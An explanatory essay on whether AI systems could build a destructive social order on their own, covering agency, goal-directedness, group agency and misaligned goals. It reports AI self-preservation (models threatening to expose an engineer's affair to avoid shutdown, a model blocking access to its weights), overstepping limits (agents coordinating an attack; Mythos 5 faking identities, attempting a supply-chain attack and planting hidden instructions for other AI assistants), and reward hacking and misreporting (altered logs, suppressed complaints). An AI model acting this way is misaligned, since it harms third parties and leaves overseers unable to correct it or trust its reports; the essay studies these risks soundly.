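# Could advanced AI systems create a destructive social order on their own, and what agency would that take?

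## What the claim says and what would count as a destructive order

A social order is the lasting arrangement of rules, institutions and power that governs a population. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take seriously the possibility that AI systems could, without human direction, produce an order that dominates or harms people on a large scale. People would have built and deployed the systems, but no person would have chosen the harmful order or directed the steps towards it.

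The worry that machines could escape human control is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all wrote about it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Experts still disagree. Some think losing control of AI could end in human extinction. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Part of the trouble is that "destructive" and "on their own" can each mean several things, and an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

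### Models, training, agents and alignment

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output. A large language model is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text. It can then write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to make the errors slightly smaller.

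Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns a wide range of information. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves. They may train it further on selected material, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. The rewards can come from human ratings or, where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics, from automatic checks. Developers influence the model's behaviour through examples and scores, and they cannot simply look up what it has learned.

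A model alone only returns an output. To make an AI agent, developers add software that runs the model in a loop and gives it memory and tools, such as a web browser or control of a computer. The agent plans a step, takes it, examines the result and plans the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". Agents can also delegate. In a system for reviewing scientific literature, a lead agent may split a question into parts and pass each part to another agent. Agents differ considerably in goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which together make up an agency profile.

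A goal here is a state of affairs that a system reliably brings about or maintains across varied situations, whether or not it has feelings or experiences. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense because it wins from many positions and against many opponents.

An AI system is aligned when its goals match human intentions and misaligned when they differ. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI debt-collection agent could match its owner's intentions perfectly and still ruin the people it deals with.

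### Three kinds of disempowerment

Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, distinguishes between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). These terms help describe what a bad order would do to people.

Domination is illegitimate power over people. You have power over someone, roughly, if you can get them to do what they otherwise would not do. This power doesn't always wrong people. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and benefit. AI systems would dominate people if they controlled a country's police and payments and used both to make people work on projects that do nothing for them. Paid work is a harder case. An AI system might grow rich and hire people at good wages for its own purposes. On one view that Bales considers, power over people is domination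 unless its holder exercises it for their benefit, so the system would dominate its employees however well it paid them. On a rival view, it would not dominate them if they did in fact benefit.

Some philosophers hold that the mere ability to control others illegitimately is already domination. By that standard, AI systems that run the army and the economy could dominate people without ever giving an order. Bales thinks this kind of domination would follow fairly readily if AI systems became powerful enough, and therefore concentrates on the more doubtful question of whether they would use that power.

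Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing something they find meaningful. AI systems could cause it without commanding anyone if they took over most farmland, energy and factories for a vast project and left people too little to live on. One system that used an enormous amount of resources could do this, but Bales notes that a great many systems that each used a small amount could do it too.

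Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, people keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say. No human process, whether a democratic vote or a dictator's whim, would still determine the broad course of events. Some people would deny that humans living this comfortably are disempowered, and Bales leaves the point partly open.

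An order is destructive if it durably does any one of these things to people. This standard is broad enough to cover a well-fed population with no say over its future as well as a starving one. It also concerns people in general. A cruel dictator who loses power to a machine also loses something, but Bales distinguishes this from the loss of democratic control and does not assume that every loss of human power is bad.

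### Extinction, disaster and loss of control

Human extinction is a different outcome, because a social order needs a living population to govern. But many decisions today are made by people who care whether humanity survives, and an order run by AI systems indifferent to human welfare would remove that protection against extinction.

A disaster also differs from an order, even when it kills many people. After a financial collapse or a long power cut, the survivors may be free to rebuild under rules of their own choosing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that severe harm and permanent harm need separate evidence. They also point out that permanent harm need not begin with a disaster. Let E stand for a permanent existential outcome, by which they mean extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or the permanent disempowerment of humanity.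 Let C stand for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers a slow loss of human influence with no visible breakdown. An estimate that includes only catastrophes omits this term, which amounts to setting its probability to zero without argument.

Handing decisions to machines does not amount to disempowerment either. Sienicki and Sienicki consider people permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. "Durably" is weaker than "permanently", so an order that ruled for three generations before people overthrew it would count as destructive, even though humanity would have recovered. The extreme case is lock-in, in which nobody inside or outside an order can change it or its values any longer.

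"Loss of control", the most common phrase in policy documents, overlaps with the idea of a destructive order but does not mean the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that copied itself across the internet and ran useless calculations might fit that description without governing anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that cases in which people cannot regain control will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, and may instead leave humanity in a dystopia or on the margins. Loss of control becomes a destructive order in those latter cases.

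### Four degrees of independence

The words "on their own" also need defining, because a harmful order could depend more or less on human choice. It helps to distinguish four degrees of this dependence.

1. **Ordered harm.** A person wants the harmful outcome and uses AI to get it, like a general who replaces reluctant soldiers with obedient machines.
2. **Harmful means.** A person sets an acceptable goal, and the system pursues it by harmful means which that person did not choose.
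3. **Unassigned goal.** The system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, for instance one that it acquired by accident in training.
4. **Nobody's goal.** No person and no system aims at the harmful outcome, which arises from the way many people, organisations and AI systems affect one another.

The claim covers harmful means, goals nobody assigned, and outcomes nobody aimed for. It excludes harm that a person orders an AI to do, because that person chose the result. The exclusion is not a judgment about which danger is greater. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misalignment and misuse are both severe dangers. They also argue that reducing misalignment can make misuse worse, because an AI that reliably does what people want is more useful to someone who wants something terrible. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk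 of catastrophic misuse. If so, work that makes AI systems less likely to create a destructive order on their own could make it easier for a person to create one.

Other classifications draw similar distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by whether the main responsibility lies with people, the AI system or the interactions in a complex system. The closest parallel is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its misuse category is a form of ordered harm but covers only users who act against the developer's wishes, whereas a developer or a government could also give the order. Its structural risks correspond to harm that is nobody's goal. They are defined as harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that changing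 one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented.

The two schemes differ on the cases in between. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes by whether the system knows it is causing harm that its developer did not intend. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. The four degrees depend instead on where the goal came from. An agent with an acceptable goal may choose harmful means knowingly or in ignorance. The difference matters little to the people who lose power, but it matters a great deal to an engineer, because better information would prevent harm caused by ignorance but might not prevent harm the agent causes knowingly.

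The boundaries are not sharp. If a person discovers that a system is using harmful means and lets it continue because the results are convenient, the case moves towards ordered harm. Cases can also be mixed. Shah and colleagues, for example, imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights.

None of the degrees requires an AI system to be conscious or hostile. An outcome that is nobody's goal does not require an AI system to gain power either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose that ability through disruption alone, and that AI far below superhuman level could cause such disruption.

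### Three routes and three invented cases

Researchers have described, or begun to observe, three processes that could lead to a destructive order.

- **Seizure of power:** an AI system, or a coalition of them, actively takes control of resources and institutions from people, which Bales calls AI takeover.
- **Self-organisation:** many agents develop shared practices and aims that nobody designed, a possibility that became less abstract in July 2026, when, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents belonging to the company OpenAI coordinated an attack on another company through a message board that nobody had authorised.
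- **Drift of institutions:** economies, cultures and states rely less and less on people and gradually stop serving them, a process that Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think could follow from present trends and incentives without any openly hostile AI.

A route is how an order comes about, and a degree is how far anyone intended it. The following invented cases show how to classify an order by the harm it does and its degree of independence.

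*The power grid.* A government instructs an AI agent to prevent power cuts at the lowest cost. The agent finds that poor districts with old wiring cause most of the faults, so it cuts off their electricity. By then it has replaced every engineer who could run the grid by hand, so the ministers who object cannot reverse the decision. For a generation, millions of people live without refrigeration, working clinics or most kinds of employment. The harm is incapacitation. The degree is harmful means, because the ministers set the goal and the agent chose the method. If the ministers had approved the method at the start, this would be ordered harm.

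In the blacklist case, AI purchasing agents at hundreds of rival companies start exchanging notes about suppliers. Within a year they follow a common rule: buy nothing from a firm whose staff overrule an AI agent. One act of disobedience can now close a factory, so people stop disobeying. This is domination, and its degree depends on whether the agents keep to the rule even when it costs their own companies money, which an investigator could check. If they do, they are maintaining a state of affairs across varied situations, which makes it an unassigned goal. If they drop the rule whenever it stops helping them buy well, the obedience is a by-product of ordinary purchasing that no one aimed for.

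*The quiet parliament.* Ministries, courts, banks and newspapers each pass more of their work to AI systems, because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Every system does what its owner asks. Fifty years later people live comfortably and still vote, but the politicians they elect can't understand or change the laws and budgets that the systems draft for one another. The harm is disenfranchisement, which nobody intended. Whether the order is destructive depends on whether voters can reclaim their power. As long as an elected government could dismiss the systems and run the country without them, voters have only delegated it.

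## What kind of agency an AI system would need

To seize power, an AI system would have to pursue an aim, keep pursuing it when people resisted, and change things in the world. Calling a system an "agent" does not settle whether it could do this. One system may plan well but act only when asked a question, while another may act continuously without planning. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung therefore describes a system's agency as a profile of five separate dimensions. Strictly speaking, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so in many pairs neither system has more agency than the other.

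### Goals, habits and the intentional stance

Dung thinks that a system without goal-directedness is not an agent. A robot that chose its movements at random could move without help and knock things over, but nothing it did would serve a purpose. In the minimal form of goal-directedness, a system seeks and maintains a goal state. Bacteria do this when they avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state.

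Words like "seeks" can seem to assume that the machine has a mind. Dung avoids this by relying on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by supposing that it has certain beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will capture an undefended queen without knowing its code. If such predictions work well across many situations, the system has those goals in Dennett's sense, and nobody needs to find anything deeper inside it. The stance adds nothing for the calculator, since anyone who knows arithmetic can already predict the display.

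The high form requires goal-directed control, which psychologists contrast with habitual control. A goal-directed system chooses actions by representing how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them. Habitual control relies only on having learned that a certain action tends to be rewarded in a certain situation. For example, someone who drives to their old office on the first day of a new job is acting from habit.

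The two kinds of control can look identical until the outcome loses its value, so the standard test, outcome devaluation, removes that value. Experimenters might train an animal to press a lever for food and then let it eat until it no longer wants the food. If it stops pressing, it was acting for the food, and if it carries on, it was acting from habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version in which researchers would train an AI agent to earn some outcome, then either set the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. One difficulty is that a system can solve such a simple task in many ways. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes another difficulty for human behaviour, which is that a single action can come from both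 kinds of control at once.

### Autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality

**Autonomy.** A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting without someone deliberately triggering it. A television can't, and neither can a basic chatbot, which does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. High autonomy also requires learning, because designers who fix most of a system's behaviour in advance still largely control it, even when absent. Cats score high because they acquire new preferences over their lives. An observer can usually judge autonomy from how much help a system needs to get started, though Dung makes an exception for systems that deceive.

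**Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without someone else carrying out the action. A system has none if it only supplies information that a person then acts on. It has low efficacy if it controls something while a person supervises and corrects it, or if it acts only in a virtual world. It has high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without assistance or monitoring. The main test is again to observe what the system does. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on the other aspects of agency.

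**Planning.** The minimal form is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, where a system will accept less now to reach a position from which it can gain more later. Reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains systems to maximize total reward over a whole sequence of actions. The high form is the ability to make coherent long-term plans. Investigators can look for evidence of planning in the system's algorithm. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo simulates possible continuations before it moves. They can also check whether a system consistently gives up minor short-term goals for more important distant ones.

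**Intentionality** means acting for reasons. Philosophers usually explain a person's reasons as beliefs and desires. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Dung counts an information-carrying state as a belief if, roughly, the system can combine it with other information and with different goals, and revises it when new evidence arrives. A system that only has beliefs is partly intentional. A fully intentional system can also consider its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them.

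Tests of this dimension could draw on a system's verbal reasoning, its internal representations and its knowledge of its own mental states. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) reviewed the evidence on language models up to early 2025. In one experiment, researchers trained models to make risky choices, and the models could describe this tendency even though the training examples never mentioned it. That suggests some self-knowledge, but Ward knew of no test of whether a model could examine its own aims and change them as a result.

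### What recent measurements found

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their measure of goal-directedness, GD, is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score the model's abilities allow − random score).

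If random choices earn 10 points, the model's abilities would allow 20, and it earns 16, then its goal-directedness (GD) is 0.6. A weak model can still reach 1 by making full use of its abilities.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained some error. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was the whole task, then used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and none made full use of its abilities on every task, although the best two came close. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. An instruction to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are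 a poor guide to current agents. The method also tests only goals that a user states in the prompt, so it would miss a goal that a model had picked up in training.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key.

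The researchers then trained small separate networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry, but on average 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one. Many errors therefore seem to come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Long plans were harder to detect. The best probe predicted the model's next move 66% of the time, against 25% by chance, but predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7% of the time. Simple changes to the internal activity did not reliably alter the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the model uses these maps and plans to choose its moves.

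Persistence varies widely between models. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how readily people and models abandoned one goal for another. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and once in each of those 10. GPT-5 also stuck to its goals more than people did on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck to them less. High persistence isn't always an advantage, because pursuing a larger aim well includes knowing when to drop a smaller one.

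### Four agency profiles

The following are rough profiles of four kinds of system under Dung's criteria. Dung assigned only some of these scores, such as the chatbot's lack of autonomy and efficacy, and the rest are estimates.

| Dimension | Chess engine | Chatbot that only answers | 2026 agent with tools and memory | Human official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High, but only within chess | Minimal | Moderate to high, with lapses | High |
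| Autonomy | Very low | None | Moderate: a person starts it, then it chooses its own steps | High |
| Efficacy | Low: acts on a virtual board | None: people act on its answers | High on computers, low in the physical world | High in person, but official acts depend on others |
| Planning | High within chess, if learned | Low | Moderate | High |
| Intentionality | None | Disputed | Partial at most, and disputed | High |

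The chess engine is a borderline case. Dung lists it as an example of minimal goal-directedness, but an engine that compares the positions its moves would lead to also meets the test for goal-directed control, though it can compare only outcomes on the board.

The agent's scores for autonomy, efficacy and planning are based mainly on incidents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes one that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The steps depended on one another, and the model acted directly on systems outside the laboratory. However, people had started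 the test, and the malicious code still needed a person's approval.

People who deal with an AI system may not recognise what kind of agent it is. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes agents along eight dimensions, including embodiment and learning, and argues that people recognise agents largely by their bodies and self-started movement. A program that recommends videos has no body and acts only when a user appears, so hardly anyone treats it as an opponent. But it learns, adapts to each user and pursues viewing time very effectively, even when the user had meant to stop watching.

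### What a seizure of power requires

Dung thinks at least four of the five dimensions matter for whether an AI system could disempower humanity. Without goals, a system would not accumulate power systematically. Without long-term planning, it probably could not complete the many steps involved. People who noticed what it was doing could stop prompting it if it lacked autonomy, or stop carrying out its instructions if it lacked efficacy.

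Autonomy and efficacy are weaker requirements than goals and planning, because their absence protects people only if people notice the danger and act on it. Dung accepts that a system without autonomy and efficacy might deceive the people who assist it, or gradually acquire both. Human rulers also depend on others. A finance minister can collect taxes only because thousands of officials and taxpayers comply. A chatbot with no efficacy of its own could have considerable power if a ministry followed its advice. To use that power for a takeover, it would still need a goal and a plan.

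The system would probably need the high form of goal-directedness. Habits repeat what has been rewarded before, and an AI system has no history of successful takeovers to repeat. A system acting from habit might still gain great power through many small steps that were each rewarded, but this would look more like the gradual drift of institutions than a seizure of power.

Even a system with all four properties would need a goal that power over people would help it achieve. How common such goals are depends partly on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means are useful for a wide range of ends. Intentionality could raise or lower the risk, because a system that can reconsider its goals may be harder to predict but may also reject a dangerous goal.

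None of Dung's five dimensions requires consciousness by definition. Dung leaves open whether only conscious beings can score high on all of them.

Whether an AI system could have free will depends on the definition. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions. The system must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and those states must make the difference to what it does. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase does not meet these conditions, but someone who plans a crime normally does. List argues that AI systems could meet them too. If so, a system capable of planning a takeover would probably have free will in this modest sense, but this would not add to the danger posed by its planning. Some people define free will as freedom from the laws of nature, which no machine has, but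 human dictators have taken power without it.

An AI system would not need moral or legal agency to take over a power grid. Moral responsibility matters mainly for deciding who deserves blame. Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency, which is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A company can sign contracts and owe damages whether or not it has a conscience, and a legislature could in principle give an AI system a similar status.

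### Do machines really have goals?

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. A program can print the sentence "I want to win", but on this view winning doesn't matter to it. Enactivist philosophers, who ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves, make the objection more precise. Fourie explains that they require an agent to set its own boundary, to have standards that arise from the conditions of its own existence, and to actively regulate its exchanges with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to large language models in 2025 and concluded that they are not agents.

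Someone could accept that conclusion and still worry about a takeover, which would require a system to be persistent but not to care about anything. To test persistence, Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower that collapsed at a certain height, then recorded whether the models tried again. Outside the Gemini family, models that had scored higher for goal-directedness on other tasks were also more likely to rebuild.

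Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested more directly whether models have a stake in their own states. They gave seven models two meaningless "zones" and, for one of them, pushed the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with good or bad states. They then stopped interfering and let the model choose between them. The models' choices followed the hidden pattern, even when the visible text was identical and only the stored internal activity differed. The effect was nearly absent in a model without post-training and emerged during training that teaches a model to favour some answers over others. This is evidence that a hidden state can act like a preference, but weaker evidence that anything matters to the model, because the experimenters created the state.

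A more practical objection is that language model agents are too unstable to hold a goal. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent during a task and across separate runs, and behave consistently. A language model retains nothing between calls unless software feeds the record back to it. Its output is also partly random and may change greatly with a small change in the prompt's wording. Memory helps, but the agent loses any commitment that a summary of its earlier work omits.

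This instability would be a serious obstacle to a plan that lasted years, and the useless key shows how easily an irrelevant object can distract a model. But the instability has limits, since Arghal and colleagues found no significant change in performance when they rotated or mirrored their mazes or swapped the start and the goal. A long plan also doesn't require a single lasting self. Governments pursue some policies for decades while all the officials change, because new officials inherit the aim through records and rules. Many short-lived copies of a model could do the same if they shared a goal and a set of files.

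The remaining objection is that talk of goals is only a manner of speaking. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Suppose we say a mouse has the goal of finding cheese to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its movements. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering fits the hypothesis as well as any other movement. It is also unclear whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, the first could even move away from it as a bluff while still trying to get it.

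It is harder to infer beliefs and goals from a language model's behaviour than from a dog's. People can often predict a dog's behaviour from what it believes because they already know roughly what dogs want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Some critics deny that language models have beliefs at all. They regard a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that reproduces statistical patterns, and they point out that it may contradict itself when a user rephrases a question.

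List replies that a model trained only to predict text may still develop states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether a given model has such states is then largely an empirical question. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues more broadly that, on many philosophical theories of belief and desire, AI agents built on language models can have both. Their plans and records are often English sentences that shape what they do next. They may still lack beliefs and desires on theories that require an internal organisation like a human's.

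List also treats the intentional stance as a source of evidence rather than a definition. If nobody can explain a system's behaviour well without mentioning goals, that is evidence that it has goals, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what the ability consists in. A lower-level explanation of the behaviour doesn't refute this, since a person who votes does so for a reason even though neurons fire when they vote.

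We can judge how dangerous a system is without settling much of this dispute. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that tries to keep administrators from accessing its weights. If assuming that the model is trying to block them predicts each of its moves, the administrators have a problem whichever theory of goals is right. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about vague goals matters more in practice, because an administrator who can't tell whether a system aims to finish its current job or to stay in operation can't predict what it will do when the job ends.

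### When a group is an agent

The goals that matter might belong to a group rather than to any single AI system. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups, such as companies, courts and states, are themselves agents. As Fourie summarises List's conditions, an agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both representations. A company with a budget, a strategy and procedures for making decisions might meet these conditions, but a crowd at a bus stop doesn't meet them as a group.

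A group's decisions can differ from the views of all its members. Suppose three AI agents run a company that is considering whether to buy a water utility. They agree that it should buy only if the price is fair, the purchase is legal and the company can run the utility. Each agent doubts a different condition and accepts the other two, so each opposes the purchase. But if they decide by majority vote on each condition, all three conditions pass two to one and the company buys the utility.

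| | Fair price? | Legal? | Able to run it? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row is inconsistent because the majority accepts every condition for buying but rejects the purchase. To act coherently, the company has to overrule the majority on at least one question. If the agents vote on the conditions and the company follows the result, it will buy the utility even though all three agents oppose the purchase. One purchase would not amount to a goal, but if this procedure reliably led to purchases across many different markets, expansion would be the company's goal even though no agent favoured it.

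Manuel Velasquez, a critic of corporate agency whom Fourie discusses, argues that only the members of a group really act. He says people have conscious minds that contain intentions, whereas a company has intentions only in an "as if" sense. If the members are AI systems whose intentions are also only "as if", there is no obvious reason to attribute agency to them rather than to the group.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as an agent if doing so correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone changes its members' circumstances. This test doesn't require deciding whether the group has a mind. Their simplest example is a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict rewards accurately, and the actor tries to choose actions that the critic rates highly.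 Jørgensen et al. prove that the combined system behaves as an agent that aims at the reward itself, although neither part does.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen's satisfaction was

U = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from person to person. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a formula of the same kind. When countries adopted the median vote, the prediction error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. Under a more elaborate voting scheme, it was 95.0% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the method did 9.3% worse than the baseline. Whether the same sort of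 population behaved like one agent therefore depended on its rules for making decisions.

The simulation was deliberately simple and contained no language models. Still, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AI agents could form group agents such as fully automated companies, either by design or because market pressure led specialised systems to cooperate. Cooperation alone would not make them a group agent. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a message board that AI agents used, but does not claim that they met every condition for corporate agency. To apply the test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose, investigators would have to change such agents' circumstances and see whether treating them as one agent still predicted their behaviour.

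## How an AI system's goals come to differ from what people intended

People build an agent for some purpose, whether it is a single model or an automated company. But developers can't write that purpose directly into a language model, and a model can do well on all the examples and rewards they train it with and still end up with the wrong goal. The reward may omit something people care about, or the model may learn a goal that matches the developers' own only in situations like those in training. A model may also behave well only because it expects someone to judge it.

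### Rewards that leave something out

Reward misspecification occurs when developers reward a system for something that only partly captures what they want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated agent to water tomatoes. They rewarded it for keeping down the number of tomatoes that looked dry. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, so it saw no dry tomatoes and earned the reward without watering anything.

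An invented example shows how the same thing could happen in a government office. A benefits agency tells an AI agent to reduce the number of complaints on record. Each month the agency wrongly stops payments to 20,000 people, and half of them complain. If N is the number of people wronged and r is the share who complain, the number of recorded complaints is

C = N × r.

The agent can lower C by reducing either the number of people wronged or the share of them who complain. Redress means finding and correcting errors before they cut off a payment. Each correction costs £200, so £1 million spares 5,000 people. Suppression means making it harder to complain. For £100,000, the agent can lengthen the form, add an identity check and close the phone line, after which only 10% of the people wronged still complain.

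| Option | Cost | People wronged | Share who complain | Recorded complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Redress | £1 million | 15,000 | 50% | 7,500 |
| Suppression | £100,000 | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |

Suppressing complaints cuts the number recorded by 80% and costs a tenth as much as redress, which cuts it by 25%. An agent whose objective is to reduce recorded complaints will therefore choose suppression. Managers also rely on complaints to learn that payments are going wrong, so the more complaints the agent suppresses, the less likely anyone is to correct it.

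Suppose an auditor notices, and the agency starts to estimate the number of people wronged through a survey. It now tells the agent to minimise

S = C + wN,

where w is the weight on each person wronged. If w is 1, redress scores 22,500 and suppression scores 22,000. Lower is better, so the agent still suppresses complaints. Redress wins only if 7,500 + 15,000w is less than 2,000 + 20,000w, which requires w to be greater than 1.1. The objective now includes what people care about, but an agent can include it and still give it too little weight.

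A manager today could tell a language model to treat complainants fairly, and the model would know what that meant. But training still uses numerical rewards. If an automatic check misses a shortcut, training rewards the shortcut. Exploiting such gaps is called reward hacking. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study from Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note that AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning that rewards results. They do not believe their own methods for improving a model's conduct would stop it from learning to reward hack where the training tasks encourage it. Models can also take an interest in the scoring itself, which seems to have been the main motive of the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026.

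### Goals that fit only the training situations

A system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a 2022 experiment that Thorstad also describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so an agent that grabbed every key it saw would open about as many chests, and earn about as much reward, as one whose goal was to open chests. When keys were later plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. The OpenAI model that picked up a useless key in a maze with no door may have had a similar habit.

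Good conduct can fail to carry over in much the same way. Kutasov and colleagues studied a test in which Claude models acted as an agent handling a company's email. In the best-known version, the agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so it taught them little about acting as an agent.

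A model in an unfamiliar situation may fall back on what it learned in pre-training, where many of the stories about AI are science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs also made it behave better in tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other scenarios tested.

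Unlike the key collector, which had learned a goal that training happened to reward, the blackmailing model may have been following an old pattern that safety training had never covered.

### The Mythos 5 incident

The most closely studied case of 2026 involves both training rewards and conduct that did not carry over. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

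In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented people to win over a software maintainer. It was attempting a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the real target might install, and it also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. The model was pursuing the goal people had assigned, finding the flag, rather than one of its own, but it chose harmful means that they would have forbidden.

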